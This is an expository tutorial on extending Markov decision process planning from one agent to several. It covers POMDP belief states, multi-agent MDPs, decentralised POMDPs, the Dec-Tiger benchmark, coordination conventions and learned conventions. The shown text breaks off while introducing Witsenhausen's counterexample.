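# Extending Markov decision process planning from one controller to several

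## Planning with one agent, and the models for several

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker that acts repeatedly in an environment whose response to each action is partly random. MDPs grew out of operations research in the 1950s and have a complete planning method, in which the decision maker identifies the current state, computes the value of each state by dynamic programming, and takes the action with the best expected result. Multi-agent planning extends the model to several decision makers, or *agents*, that control one process together.

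*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of two robots that clear rubbish from an office. Either robot can carry a small bin alone, but a large bin needs both. Each robot observes its own battery level and only the nearby bins, and constant radio contact would overload the office network. The robots share a goal, but each lacks some of the other's information, and the effect of one robot's action depends on what the other does at the same moment. The single-agent method handles neither difficulty because it assumes that one agent has all the available information and chooses every action.

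### One agent that sees the state

An MDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy maps states to actions, and the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. The total covers either a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* $h$, or an unlimited future. With an unlimited future, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

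Write $V^*(s)$ for the largest expected total that the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards. The Bellman optimality equation ties these values together:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the state it leads to. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from a guess, usually $V_0=0$ everywhere, and repeatedly substituting the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one.

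Take a machine that is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing earns nothing and always yields a good machine. With $\gamma=0.9$, two sweeps give:

| State | $V_0$ | Sweep 1: run / repair | $V_1$ | Sweep 2: run / repair | $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 | 16.3 / 9 | 16.3 |
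| Worn | 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 | 7.6 / 9 | 9 |

The entry 16.3 is $10+0.9\,(0.5\times10+0.5\times4)$. In the worn state, the best action changes between the sweeps. With one step left, repair gives up 4 and gains nothing. With two steps left, repair gives up 4 now for a good machine worth 10 at the next step, and $0.9\times10=9$ is more than the $4+0.9\times4=7.6$ from not repairing. $V_k$ is also the exact answer to the problem with $k$ steps to go. Because the best action can depend on the number of steps left, a finite-horizon policy needs a separate *decision rule*, a map from what the agent knows to an action, for each time step.

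Further sweeps bring the values to about 69.0 for the good state and 62.1 for the worn one. The values must converge because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the method takes little computation because the choice at one state needs nothing from the other states except their values, so the planner can treat the states one at a time. Randomising never helps, since a random choice is worth an average of the actions in it, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues note in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that randomising remains unnecessary for several agents that share a reward. Once the agents hold separate information, however, the planner can no longer treat situations one at a time.

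### One agent that does not see the state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as an MDP, but the agent cannot observe the state directly. After each action the agent receives an observation $o$ from a finite set $\Omega$, with probability $O(o\mid a,s')$ when the action $a$ has led to the state $s'$. The agent therefore cannot look up an action by state. It could choose based on its whole history of actions and observations, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

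The remedy is the *belief state* $b$, the probability distribution over states given everything the agent has seen and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief:

$$b_{a,o}(s')=\frac{O(o\mid a,s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one.

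The usual illustration is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other, and an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If both doors are equally likely at the start, one sound from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)\approx0.97$, while a sound from the right returns it to 0.5. Ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 sequences of sounds, but the belief depends only on the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right, which has eleven possible values.

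Suppose the rewards are 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. If the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the treasure is behind the right-hand door, opening that door has an expected reward of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$, so the agent should listen again. At 0.97, the expected reward is about 6.7. A policy over beliefs can thus weigh the value of more information against the penalty for gathering it. Oliehoek and Amato observe that classical control typically computes one estimate of the state and then acts as if it were certain.

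Beliefs bring the Bellman equation back because they have the Markov property that observations lack. The current belief and action fix the expected reward, the probability of each observation, and the belief that follows each observation. Nothing else in the history matters, so the beliefs can serve as the states of a new MDP:

$$V^*(b)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

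Karl Åström established this conversion in 1965. It is exact, meaning that the best achievable value after any history equals the value of the belief that history produces. The resulting state space is infinite, since a belief is a list of probabilities. In 1973, Smallwood and Sondik showed that for any finite horizon the value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, so a computer can still store it. Both results require the agent's history to contain all the evidence that anyone in the system has about the state, a condition that is easy to overlook when there is only one agent.

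### Several agents with one reward

Economists studied groups with common goals and separate information before anyone connected the subject with MDPs. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) drew on the theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication to analyse teams, a deliberately simple kind of organisation whose members want the same outcome but know different things and control different decisions. Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, supplied mathematics for teams that decide once; the work appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962 under Radner's name. Control theorists extended such problems to processes that unfold over time, calling the subject decentralised stochastic control. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) belongs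 to that tradition and builds on a series of papers by Hans Witsenhausen, including his 1973 standard form for sequential decision problems.

In artificial intelligence the question came up from the other side, from people who already had good single-agent methods. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, asked how far methods from single-agent planning and learning apply to several agents, and proposed the multiagent MDP, or MMDP, as the setting for an answer. An MMDP is a tuple

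$$\langle I,\,S,\,\{A_i\},\,T,\,R,\,h\rangle$$

where $I=\{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of agents and $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is one action per agent, and both the transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ and the single shared reward $R(s,\mathbf a)$ depend on it. Every agent sees the state.

A single controller that chose every agent's action would face an ordinary MDP, though a large one, because ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Agents that choose separately may still fail to coordinate when several joint actions are equally good.

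Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000, took away the common view of the state. They had in mind robot football teams, power grids and communication networks. The tractable algorithms they knew of for such problems required the agents to pool their information at regular intervals, and they wanted to know whether the difficulty was inherent. Their model, the decentralised POMDP or Dec-POMDP, is in its now usual form a tuple

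$$\langle I,\,S,\,\{A_i\},\,T,\,R,\,\{\Omega_i\},\,O,\,h,\,b_0\rangle$$

The model adds a set of observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent, a joint observation function $O(\mathbf o\mid\mathbf a,s')$ and a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state. At each step all agents act at once, the process moves to a new state, and it emits a joint observation $\mathbf o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$, of which agent $i$ receives only $o_i$. Agents do not see one another's actions or the reward. The reward is hidden because it can carry information about the state, and Oliehoek and Amato insist that anything an agent learns while acting must appear among its observations. Messages between agents must also be modelled as actions and observations.

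Agent $i$ therefore acts on its *local history*, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A *local policy* $\pi_i$ maps local histories to actions, and a *joint policy* $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ is one local policy per agent. The planning problem is to find the joint policy with the largest value

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\;\Big|\;b_0,\pi\Big]$$

Bernstein and colleagues defined local policies over observations alone. The policies don't need past actions as input, because an agent that follows a deterministic policy can reconstruct its own past actions from its observations. The planner knows the whole model and computes all the local policies in advance. At run time, each agent knows the others' policies but not their observations.

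A decentralised MDP, or Dec-MDP, is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' observations together determine the state. Formally, some function $J$ from joint observations to states satisfies $J(\mathbf o)=s'$ whenever $O(\mathbf o\mid\mathbf a,s')>0$. For example, a problem is a Dec-MDP if its state is just the list of robot positions and each robot observes its own position exactly. No single robot knows the state, though the name may suggest otherwise, because a robot needs the others' observations to apply $J$.

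| Model | What it adds to the single-agent model | What an agent acts on | With one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDP | Joint actions | The state | MDP |
| Dec-MDP | Joint actions; separate observations that together reveal the state | Its local history | MDP |
| Dec-POMDP | Joint actions; separate observations | Its local history | POMDP |

The last column follows from setting $n=1$. Joint actions and joint observations are then those of a single agent, so the Dec-POMDP tuple becomes the POMDP tuple. A Dec-MDP becomes an MDP because the single agent's observation reveals the state. Every MMDP is a Dec-MDP in which each agent's observation identifies the state, and every Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP. If each agent has its own reward function, the same tuple describes a partially observable stochastic game, where the best joint policy may no longer be well defined.

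### What counts as carrying a tool over

Agreement at $n=1$ confirms that a definition is sound, but not that a method that works for one agent also works for two. Answering Boutilier's question requires a standard for that, and Garrido-Merchán gives a strict one. Even if two models have similar equations, a translation from one to the other must preserve the value of each joint policy, and therefore the set of optimal solutions.

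Each policy over beliefs has the same value in the belief-state MDP as in the POMDP, and an optimal policy for the belief-state MDP is also optimal for the POMDP.

A common shortcut in multi-agent work is to treat the other agents as part of the environment and solve a single-agent problem for the one that remains. The shortcut is exact if the others follow fixed, known policies and the hidden part of the state includes whatever they remember. The solution is then the remaining agent's best reply to those policies. If the others are changing their policies too, the transition probabilities the agent faces also change, so there is no single MDP for it to solve.

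A tool that fails the test may still be useful. Giving agents more information cannot lower the best value they can reach, so solving a Dec-POMDP as if every agent saw the state gives an upper bound on its true value. The bound can be very loose, and the agents may be unable to carry out the policy that attains it.

### The two-agent tiger problem

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) turned the tiger problem into a test case for two agents. This version, called Dec-Tiger, has been a standard benchmark since and is small enough to calculate by hand.

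The problem has two states, tiger left and tiger right, each with probability 0.5 at the start. Each agent has three actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen. While both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is. When either agent opens a door, the problem resets, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

After every step, each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right. If both agents listened, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Both are then right with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they hear different sides with probability 0.255. If either agent opened a door, both hear a side at random. Because both agents can be wrong at once, their joint observation does not reveal the state, so Dec-Tiger is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP.

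The team receives the following rewards, whichever agent does which part:

| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |

Oliehoek and Amato give the same numbers in their book. Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward function, in which opening the right-hand door together carries no penalty when the tiger is behind it. A published value for "the tiger problem" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reward table was used.

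The rewards strongly favour acting together. Suppose both agents put the probability of "tiger left" at 0.85. If both open the right-hand door, the expected reward is $0.85\times20-0.15\times50=9.5$. If one opens it while the other listens, the expected reward is $0.85\times9-0.15\times101=-7.5$. The same evidence can therefore justify opening the door or leaving it closed, so an agent needs to know what its partner is about to do as well as how likely each state is.

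With a horizon of one step, the agents have no evidence about where the tiger is, and the best joint action is for both to listen, which gives −2. Opening the same door together would average −15, having one agent open a door while the other listens would average −46, and opening different doors would give −100. Agents that could see the tiger would collect 20 at every step, so the upper bound from full visibility is 22 points too high even for one step.

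Two features of the benchmark are artificial. The process continues after a door opens, so the agents can win the treasure repeatedly, and they never observe what was behind the door. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) acknowledges that it would be more natural to end the episode there, or at least to let the agents see what they had found. An agent that listens while its partner opens a door cannot tell that the problem has reset, unless it can infer from its partner's policy that a door has opened. Otherwise, it keeps combining new sounds with old evidence about a tiger that may have moved.

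## Choosing joint actions when every agent sees the state

Since an MMDP is an ordinary MDP for a single controller, its Bellman equation only needs a joint action $\mathbf a$ in place of a single one:

$$Q^*(s,\mathbf a)=R(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_{\mathbf a}Q^*(s,\mathbf a)$$

$Q^*(s,\mathbf a)$ is the value of taking the joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Value iteration converges as it does for one agent. Garrido-Merchán notes that the optimal value of this joint MDP is the largest value any joint policy can reach, and that some deterministic joint policy reaches it.

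### The size of the joint action set

Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and an eleventh agent multiplies that number by five. Value iteration computes $Q^*$ for every joint action in every state. With 1,000 states, one sweep takes nearly ten billion evaluations, each of which sums over the possible next states. The running time is polynomial in the size of the transition table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

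A cheaper approach improves one agent's action at a time while the others stay fixed. For ten agents with five actions, one pass then takes 50 evaluations per state. The search can get stuck, however, at a joint policy that is *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that no single agent can improve it by changing its own part alone. Garrido-Merchán gives a one-state game in which such a policy is far from the best. Each cell shows the reward that both agents share:

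| | Agent 2: x | Agent 2: y | Agent 2: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: x | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent 1: y | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1: z | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the search starts with both agents choosing z, the team earns 4. The reward drops to 0 if either agent switches alone, so the search stops at z, even though the team would earn 10 if both chose x. The search also stops if both agents start by choosing y.

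Finding the true maximum without listing every joint action requires structure in the problem, such as rewards that each depend on only a few agents. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr keep the single large MDP but approximate its value function by a weighted sum of simpler functions.

### Two optimal policies that earn nothing

Agents that choose their actions separately can fail to coordinate even in tiny problems. In Boutilier's example, two agents each move left or right. They earn 1 if they end up on the same side and 0 otherwise, so "both left" and "both right" are both optimal. Suppose each agent solves the joint MDP separately and follows its own part of the solution it finds. If one finds "both left" and the other finds "both right", they end up on different sides and earn 0, even though each followed its part of an optimal joint policy.

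Randomising doesn't solve this. If the first agent goes left with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

When both agents toss fair coins, they earn 1/2 on average, and neither can do better by changing its own probability while the other keeps tossing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The left-right game has three Nash equilibria, two worth 1 and one worth 1/2. The agents therefore face an equilibrium selection problem, since they must all arrive at the same good equilibrium.

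A central controller does not have this problem. It could toss one coin to choose a side and send both agents there, which is also optimal in the joint MDP. Two agents tossing separate coins cannot reproduce that policy. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the reduction to a joint MDP is exact when one controller issues the joint actions, but that agents choosing separately will in general also need a common tie-breaking rule or a shared random seed.

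Agents that fail to coordinate can lose much more than the reward they missed. *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) uses a game with two optimal joint actions worth 10, a safe joint action worth 2, and a penalty if the agents choose parts of different optimal joint actions. With a penalty of 100, agents that each choose at random between their parts of the two optimal joint actions average −45.

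### One game for each state

Boutilier broke the coordination problem down by state. An action is *potentially individually optimal* for agent $i$ in state $s$ if it belongs to at least one joint action that maximises $Q^*(s,\cdot)$. In the left-right example, both actions are potentially individually optimal for both agents.

A state poses a coordination problem if the agents can each choose an action from some optimal joint action and still end up with a combination that is not optimal. This cannot happen if only one joint action is optimal, because each agent then has only one such action to choose. Several optimal joint actions do not necessarily create a problem either. For example, if one agent has two routes that work equally well with anything its partner might sensibly do, it can take either.

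The *state game* at $s$ is the one-shot game in which each agent $i$ chooses an action from $A_i$ and every agent receives $Q^*(s,\mathbf a)$. Because $Q^*$ includes the long-run consequences, the agents can consider each state game separately. If they choose a maximising joint action in every one, their joint policy is greedy with respect to $V^*$ and therefore optimal.

This decomposition avoids the need to compare whole policies, but it assumes that the agents will coordinate in all later states, since $V^*$ is the value of taking the best joint action in every state. The assumption is safe if the agents have a reliable way of choosing among tied joint actions before they start.

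### Conventions that a designer imposes

The simplest such way is a convention, like the rule of driving on one particular side of the road. Boutilier's lexicographic convention needs an ordering of the agents and, for each agent, an ordering of its actions. Every agent knows all the orderings and carries out the same steps:

1. Compute the set of optimal joint actions in the current state.
2. For the first agent in the order, find its earliest action that appears in the set, and discard every joint action in which the first agent does something else.
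3. Repeat this for the second agent using the joint actions that remain, then for the third, and so on.
4. Take your own part of the one joint action that is left.

Each step keeps at least one optimal joint action, so the set never becomes empty. After the last agent's step, every component is fixed, so exactly one joint action remains. All agents reach the same joint action because they apply the same rule to the same set. Repeating this in every state gives an optimal joint policy that requires no messages at run time.

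The ordering of agents is essential. Suppose two robots must leave by different doors, so the optimal joint actions are (left, right) and (right, left), and both robots list "left" first. If each robot took its earliest candidate, they would collide at the left door. Under the full rule, the first robot chooses left, which eliminates (right, left), so the second robot takes the right door.

The convention requires someone to label the agents and actions before the process starts, and each agent must know its own label. Agents that have never met may have no labels in common. The convention also doesn't shrink the joint action set, so computing the set of optimal joint actions takes just as long as before.

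The agents must also agree exactly on which joint actions are tied. In the left-right game, suppose the first agent values both optimal joint actions at 1, but a rounding error makes the second agent value "both left" at 0.999. The first agent breaks the tie in favour of left. The second sees no tie and goes right, so they lose the entire reward because of an error of 0.001.

The forum post *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* shows that noise in the agents' estimates makes this trouble hard to avoid. Suppose two agents go right when left is clearly worse and left when it is clearly better. If each estimates the reward for left with independent noise, its probability of going left changes continuously with the true reward. At some reward in between, one agent goes left with probability 1/2, so the two choose different directions half the time whatever the other agent does. The agents can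 solve this problem with shared randomness but not with separate randomness. However, this result concerns the worst case over possible rewards. Agents that have a prior distribution over the reward and care about their average result need no randomness.

### Conventions that agents learn

Agents that meet the same state game repeatedly can also develop a convention by themselves. Boutilier studied this in a 1996 companion paper, *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*. The agents know the payoffs but not what their partners will do. Each agent counts how often its partner has taken each action, treats the proportions as probabilities, and chooses the best reply, picking at random among equally good replies. This method is called fictitious play. Boutilier's Bayesian version starts the counts at prior values, such as 1 for each action.

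In the left-right game, each agent therefore starts by tossing a coin. If both go left, each agent's counts favour left by 2 to 1, and they both go left from then on. If the first agent goes left and the second goes right, each expects the other to repeat its move, so they switch sides and fail to coordinate again. Their counts are then tied at 2 to 2, so they toss coins again in the third round. The chance that they are still uncoordinated is 1/2 after the first round, 1/4 after the third and 1/8 after the fifth.

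Larger games did not slow this down. In a game where ten agents had ten actions each and earned the full reward only if all of them chose the same action, coordination was almost certain by the fourth play, averaged over 30 trials. According to Boutilier, a larger group's random choices are more likely to make one action more common than the others, and the agents then converge on it.

Unequal payoffs for failure had a stronger effect. Suppose the agents earn 4 if they choose the same side, 1 if the first goes left and the second right, and 0 if they do the reverse. If the first agent thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either side, going left is worth 2.5 and going right is worth 2, so it goes left. The second agent goes right by the same reasoning. For five rounds, the agents move back and forth between the two failures as they update their counts, and neither tosses a coin.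 The first agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will go right does not equal 4/7, the point at which both of its actions are equally good, until the sixth round. The second agent is indifferent at the same moment, so they have a chance to match. If they fail, the next chance comes seven rounds later.

All of this assumes that agents see one another's actions. Boutilier thought this unrealistic, since an agent usually sees only the result, which may differ from what its partner tried to do. So he let each move fail with probability 0.1 and send the agent to the opposite side. After a mismatch, the Bayesian learner adds 0.1 to one count and 0.9 to the other, raising them from 1 each to 1.1 and 1.9. After a second mismatch, the counts are about 1.94 and 2.06. Because the counts are not equal, the agents do not choose at random, and they keep switching sides until a move happens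 to fail.

As a result, in tests with failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2, the agents took longer to coordinate when their actions were more reliable. Accidental failures had the same effect as deliberate experiments. Letting the agents randomise between nearly equal replies helped slightly. A version of fictitious play that estimates the partner's action from the outcome alone, without prior beliefs, worked much better. It always adds exactly 0.9 and 0.1 to the counts, so two opposite mismatches bring them back to a tie.

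These learners never stop deliberating, and a run of bad luck can push them out of a good equilibrium. To prevent this, Boutilier had the agents permanently discard any optimal joint action that makes the latest outcome less likely than another optimal joint action does. If both agents end up on the left, that outcome has probability 0.81 under "both left" and 0.01 under "both right", so both agents discard "both right", even if they had both tried to go right. Each agent must ignore what it knows about its own attempt, because otherwise the two might permanently discard different joint actions.

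If the agents end up on different sides, the two explanations are equally likely and neither is discarded. The rule cannot distinguish between two optimal joint actions that produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Boutilier described the experiments as suggestive, not conclusive. Most used two agents with two actions, and all gave the agents a correct model of the game. Agents that must also learn the payoffs face the added problem that their partners' behaviour changes while they learn.

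### Planning with the coordination mechanism in the state

The values in the state games can be too high while the agents are still learning to coordinate, because $V^*$ assumes that they already coordinate in every state. The agents may therefore enter a state that is worth much less to them than its $V^*$ value.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe a game called "Opt In or Out" that shows how ordinary value iteration can overvalue a choice that depends on coordination. The first agent alone decides whether the team opts out for a safe reward of 6 or opts in. If the team opts in, both agents choose between two actions, receiving 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The process then starts again. Ordinary value iteration assigns opting in a value of 10 per round, but agents that have no convention yet and choose at random will average 0 in the first round.

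Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, corrected this by extending value iteration to pairs $(s,c)$, where $s$ is the original state and $c$ is the state of the coordination mechanism, such as the counts in fictitious play. For each $c$, the mechanism determines how likely the agents are to choose each joint action and how $c$ changes afterwards. The planner can weigh the chance of coordinating now, the loss from failing, and the benefit of having a convention later.

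Take a simple mechanism for "Opt In or Out": the agents choose at random until they match and then repeat the matching action forever. Here $c$ has only two values, settled and unsettled. Let $U_k$ be the best expected total for unsettled agents with $k$ rounds left, without discounting. Settled agents with $k$ rounds left earn $10k$, so

$$U_k=\max\Big\{\,6+U_{k-1},\;\;\tfrac12\big[10+10(k-1)\big]+\tfrac12\big[-10+U_{k-1}\big]\Big\},\qquad U_0=0$$

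The first term is the value of opting out, and the second is the value of opting in.

| Rounds left | Settled | Unsettled, opting in now | Unsettled, opting out now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 30 |

Ordinary value iteration uses the "settled" column for all agents and always recommends opting in. The extended version recommends opting in to unsettled agents if more than four rounds remain, and with exactly four left, both choices are equally good. With five rounds left, the chance of earning 10 in every later round justifies the risk of losing 10 now. If the agents keep failing, they should give up once three rounds remain. No policy that depends only on $s$ can express this plan, because settled agents should still opt in at that point.

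Unreliable actions reduce the benefit of a convention. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier report that opting in remains optimal when an action has the opposite effect with probability 0.05, but that opting in and opting out have roughly equal value when the probability is about 0.11. At that level, even agents that have settled on a convention coordinate only about 80% of the time, earning an average of about 6.1 per round.

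The extension multiplies the number of states by the number of states in the mechanism, and the counts in fictitious play can grow without limit. The counts can't simply be reduced to "settled" and "unsettled", because unsettled agents can have different prospects. In the left-right example, agents that have just missed each other once are certain to miss again on the next attempt, so their prospects are worse than those of agents just starting out. Boutilier's paper also examines generalising a mechanism so that agents can carry a convention from one state to similar ones. The related question of when a team should coordinate is still under study, as in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (Probine and colleagues, 2026).

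Separate agents can carry out a plan over pairs $(s,c)$ only if each knows both $s$ and $c$. If they all see the state and one another's actions, they can update $c$ from the same events. But if an agent updates its counts using private knowledge of what it tried to do, as in Boutilier's Bayesian model with hidden actions, its partner cannot compute those counts, even though both see the full state.

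## Why an agent's own belief about the state is not enough

In a Dec-POMDP, it is not enough for each agent to keep its own belief about the state and act on it, as a single agent does in a POMDP. Dec-Tiger is small enough to show exactly where this approach fails.

### Sure of the tiger, unsure of the partner

Suppose both agents listen twice, and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left both times. It now believes with probability 0.970 that the tiger is on the left, just as a lone agent would after hearing the same sounds.

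Agent 2 has meanwhile heard two sounds of its own. The chance that both came from the left is 0.7225 if the tiger is there and 0.0225 if it is not. Agent 1 doesn't know which case holds, so it averages over the two:

$$0.970\times0.7225+0.030\times0.0225\approx0.701$$

Agent 1 is 97% sure where the tiger is but only 70% sure that agent 2 heard the same thing. There is a 25.5% chance that agent 2 heard one sound from each side and a 4.4% chance that it heard two from the right.

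As agent 1 listens more, it becomes more certain where the tiger is but less certain that agent 2 has heard the same sounds. After three sounds from the left, it assigns probability 0.995 to the tiger being on the left, but only 0.61 to agent 2 having heard the same three sounds. However, the team doesn't need the two histories to be identical. If agent 2's policy is to follow the majority of its three sounds, it will favour the left with probability 0.93.

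If the agents could share the sounds they heard, they could keep what Oliehoek and Amato call a joint belief, the distribution over states given everyone's actions and observations. Adding agent 2's two sounds to agent 1's would put the probability of "tiger left" at 0.999, 0.97 or 0.5, but agent 1 cannot tell which, because it does not know what agent 2 heard.

### One belief, two best actions

Now suppose that two steps remain, and compare two policies that agent 2 might be following:

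- **Early:** if both of its sounds came from the same side, agent 2 opens the opposite door now. Otherwise it listens. At the last step it listens in any case.
- **Patient:** agent 2 listens now. At the last step it opens the door opposite the side it has heard more often.

If agent 1 opens the right-hand door now and its partner is early, six cases are possible:

| Agent 2 heard | Agent 2 now | Tiger left: probability, reward | Tiger right: probability, reward |
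|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | Opens right | 0.7007, +20 | 0.0007, −50 |
| One of each | Listens | 0.2473, +9 | 0.0077, −101 |
| Right twice | Opens left | 0.0218, −100 | 0.0218, −100 |

The expected reward is 11.1. Opening the door resets the problem, so at the last step agent 1 has no evidence and does best to listen, which gives the team a reward of −2. The total is 9.1.

With a patient partner, opening the right-hand door gives an immediate expected reward of $0.970\times9-0.030\times101\approx5.7$. But agent 2 does not notice the resulting reset. At the last step it still counts the sounds it heard before the reset, and it chooses the right-hand door with probability 0.83. Agent 1's best reply is to open the right-hand door too, with an expected reward of $0.83\times(-15)+0.17\times(-100)\approx-29.5$. If agent 1 listens now instead, it can open the right-hand door at the last step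 if its third sound also comes from the left, and otherwise listen again.

| Agent 2's policy | Agent 1 opens right now | Agent 1 listens now |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Patient | −23.9 | 8.4 |

Agent 1 has the same evidence and the same belief of 0.97 in both rows, but it should open the door in one and listen in the other. No value function $V(b)$ over its belief about the tiger can lead to both actions.

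The figure of 0.97 is correct only if agent 2 listened both times. If agent 2 had opened a door at the first step, agent 1's first sound would have been noise and its belief would be 0.85. If agent 2 had opened a door at the second step, agent 1's belief would be 0.5. The Bayes update requires the joint action, but each agent knows only its own action.

### Beliefs that include the partner's plans

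To choose well, agent $i$ needs a distribution over everything that affects its future reward. Besides the state, that includes what the other agents will do from now on. Write $q_{-i}$ for the others' remaining policies, meaning the plans they will follow given what they have already seen. A *multi-agent belief* $b_i(s,q_{-i})$ assigns a probability to each combination of a state and such plans. The value of agent $i$'s own remaining policy $q_i$ is then

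$$V(b_i,q_i)=\sum_{s,\,q_{-i}}b_i(s,q_{-i})\,V(s,q_i,q_{-i})$$

where $V(s,q_i,q_{-i})$ is the expected total reward when the process is in state $s$ and the agents follow these plans.

The six probabilities in the first table above form a multi-agent belief. With an early partner, 0.7007 is the probability that the tiger is on the left and agent 2 will open the right-hand door now, then listen. With a patient partner, it is the probability that the tiger is on the left and agent 2 will listen now, then open the right-hand door. The probabilities match because agent 2 heard the same sounds in both cases, but the plans attached to them differ.

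Agent 1 can therefore compute this belief only once agent 2's policy is fixed, because the policy connects what agent 2 may have heard with what it will do next. In a POMDP, the single agent's belief after a given sequence of actions and observations is the same whatever policy chose the actions, so the planner can compute the value of every belief first and then derive the policy from those values. With two agents, the planner needs each agent's policy to compute the other's beliefs.

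Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, explain that what one agent sees and does affects what the others see and do, which makes it unclear what should serve as the state for dynamic programming. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, observed that nobody had yet found a compact belief state for several agents, so in practice each agent had to remember its entire list of observations.

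One way to break this circular dependence is to improve one agent's policy at a time, but this may stop at a joint policy that is only person-by-person optimal. Another is to plan over occupancy states, which are joint distributions over the state and all agents' local histories. When agents have separate goals, each may also have to form beliefs about the others' beliefs.

### Classical and non-classical information

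Control theorists describe the same difficulty in terms of the *information structure*, which specifies what each agent knows and when. In a *classical* information structure, each decision maker knows everything that earlier decision makers knew, including what they did. A single agent with a perfect memory always satisfies this condition. Dynamic programming summarises the past by what the current decision maker knows, so it relies on this condition.

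All other structures are *non-classical*. According to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025), the condition can fail because the decision makers have different information at the same moment, or because information available at one time is unavailable later. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) classes Dec-POMDPs as non-classical on both grounds.

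Giving each agent a perfect memory does not make the information structure classical. In Dec-Tiger, each agent can remember every sound it has heard, but at the third step agent 2 still doesn't know what agent 1 heard at the first.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen used a problem with two agents who act once each to show that linear policies can be suboptimal under a non-classical information structure, even with a linear system, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Under classical information, the best policies for this well-understood family of problems are linear.

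A number $x_0$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first agent sees it exactly and adds $u_1$. The second agent sees the result through noise $v$, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and subtracts $u_2$:

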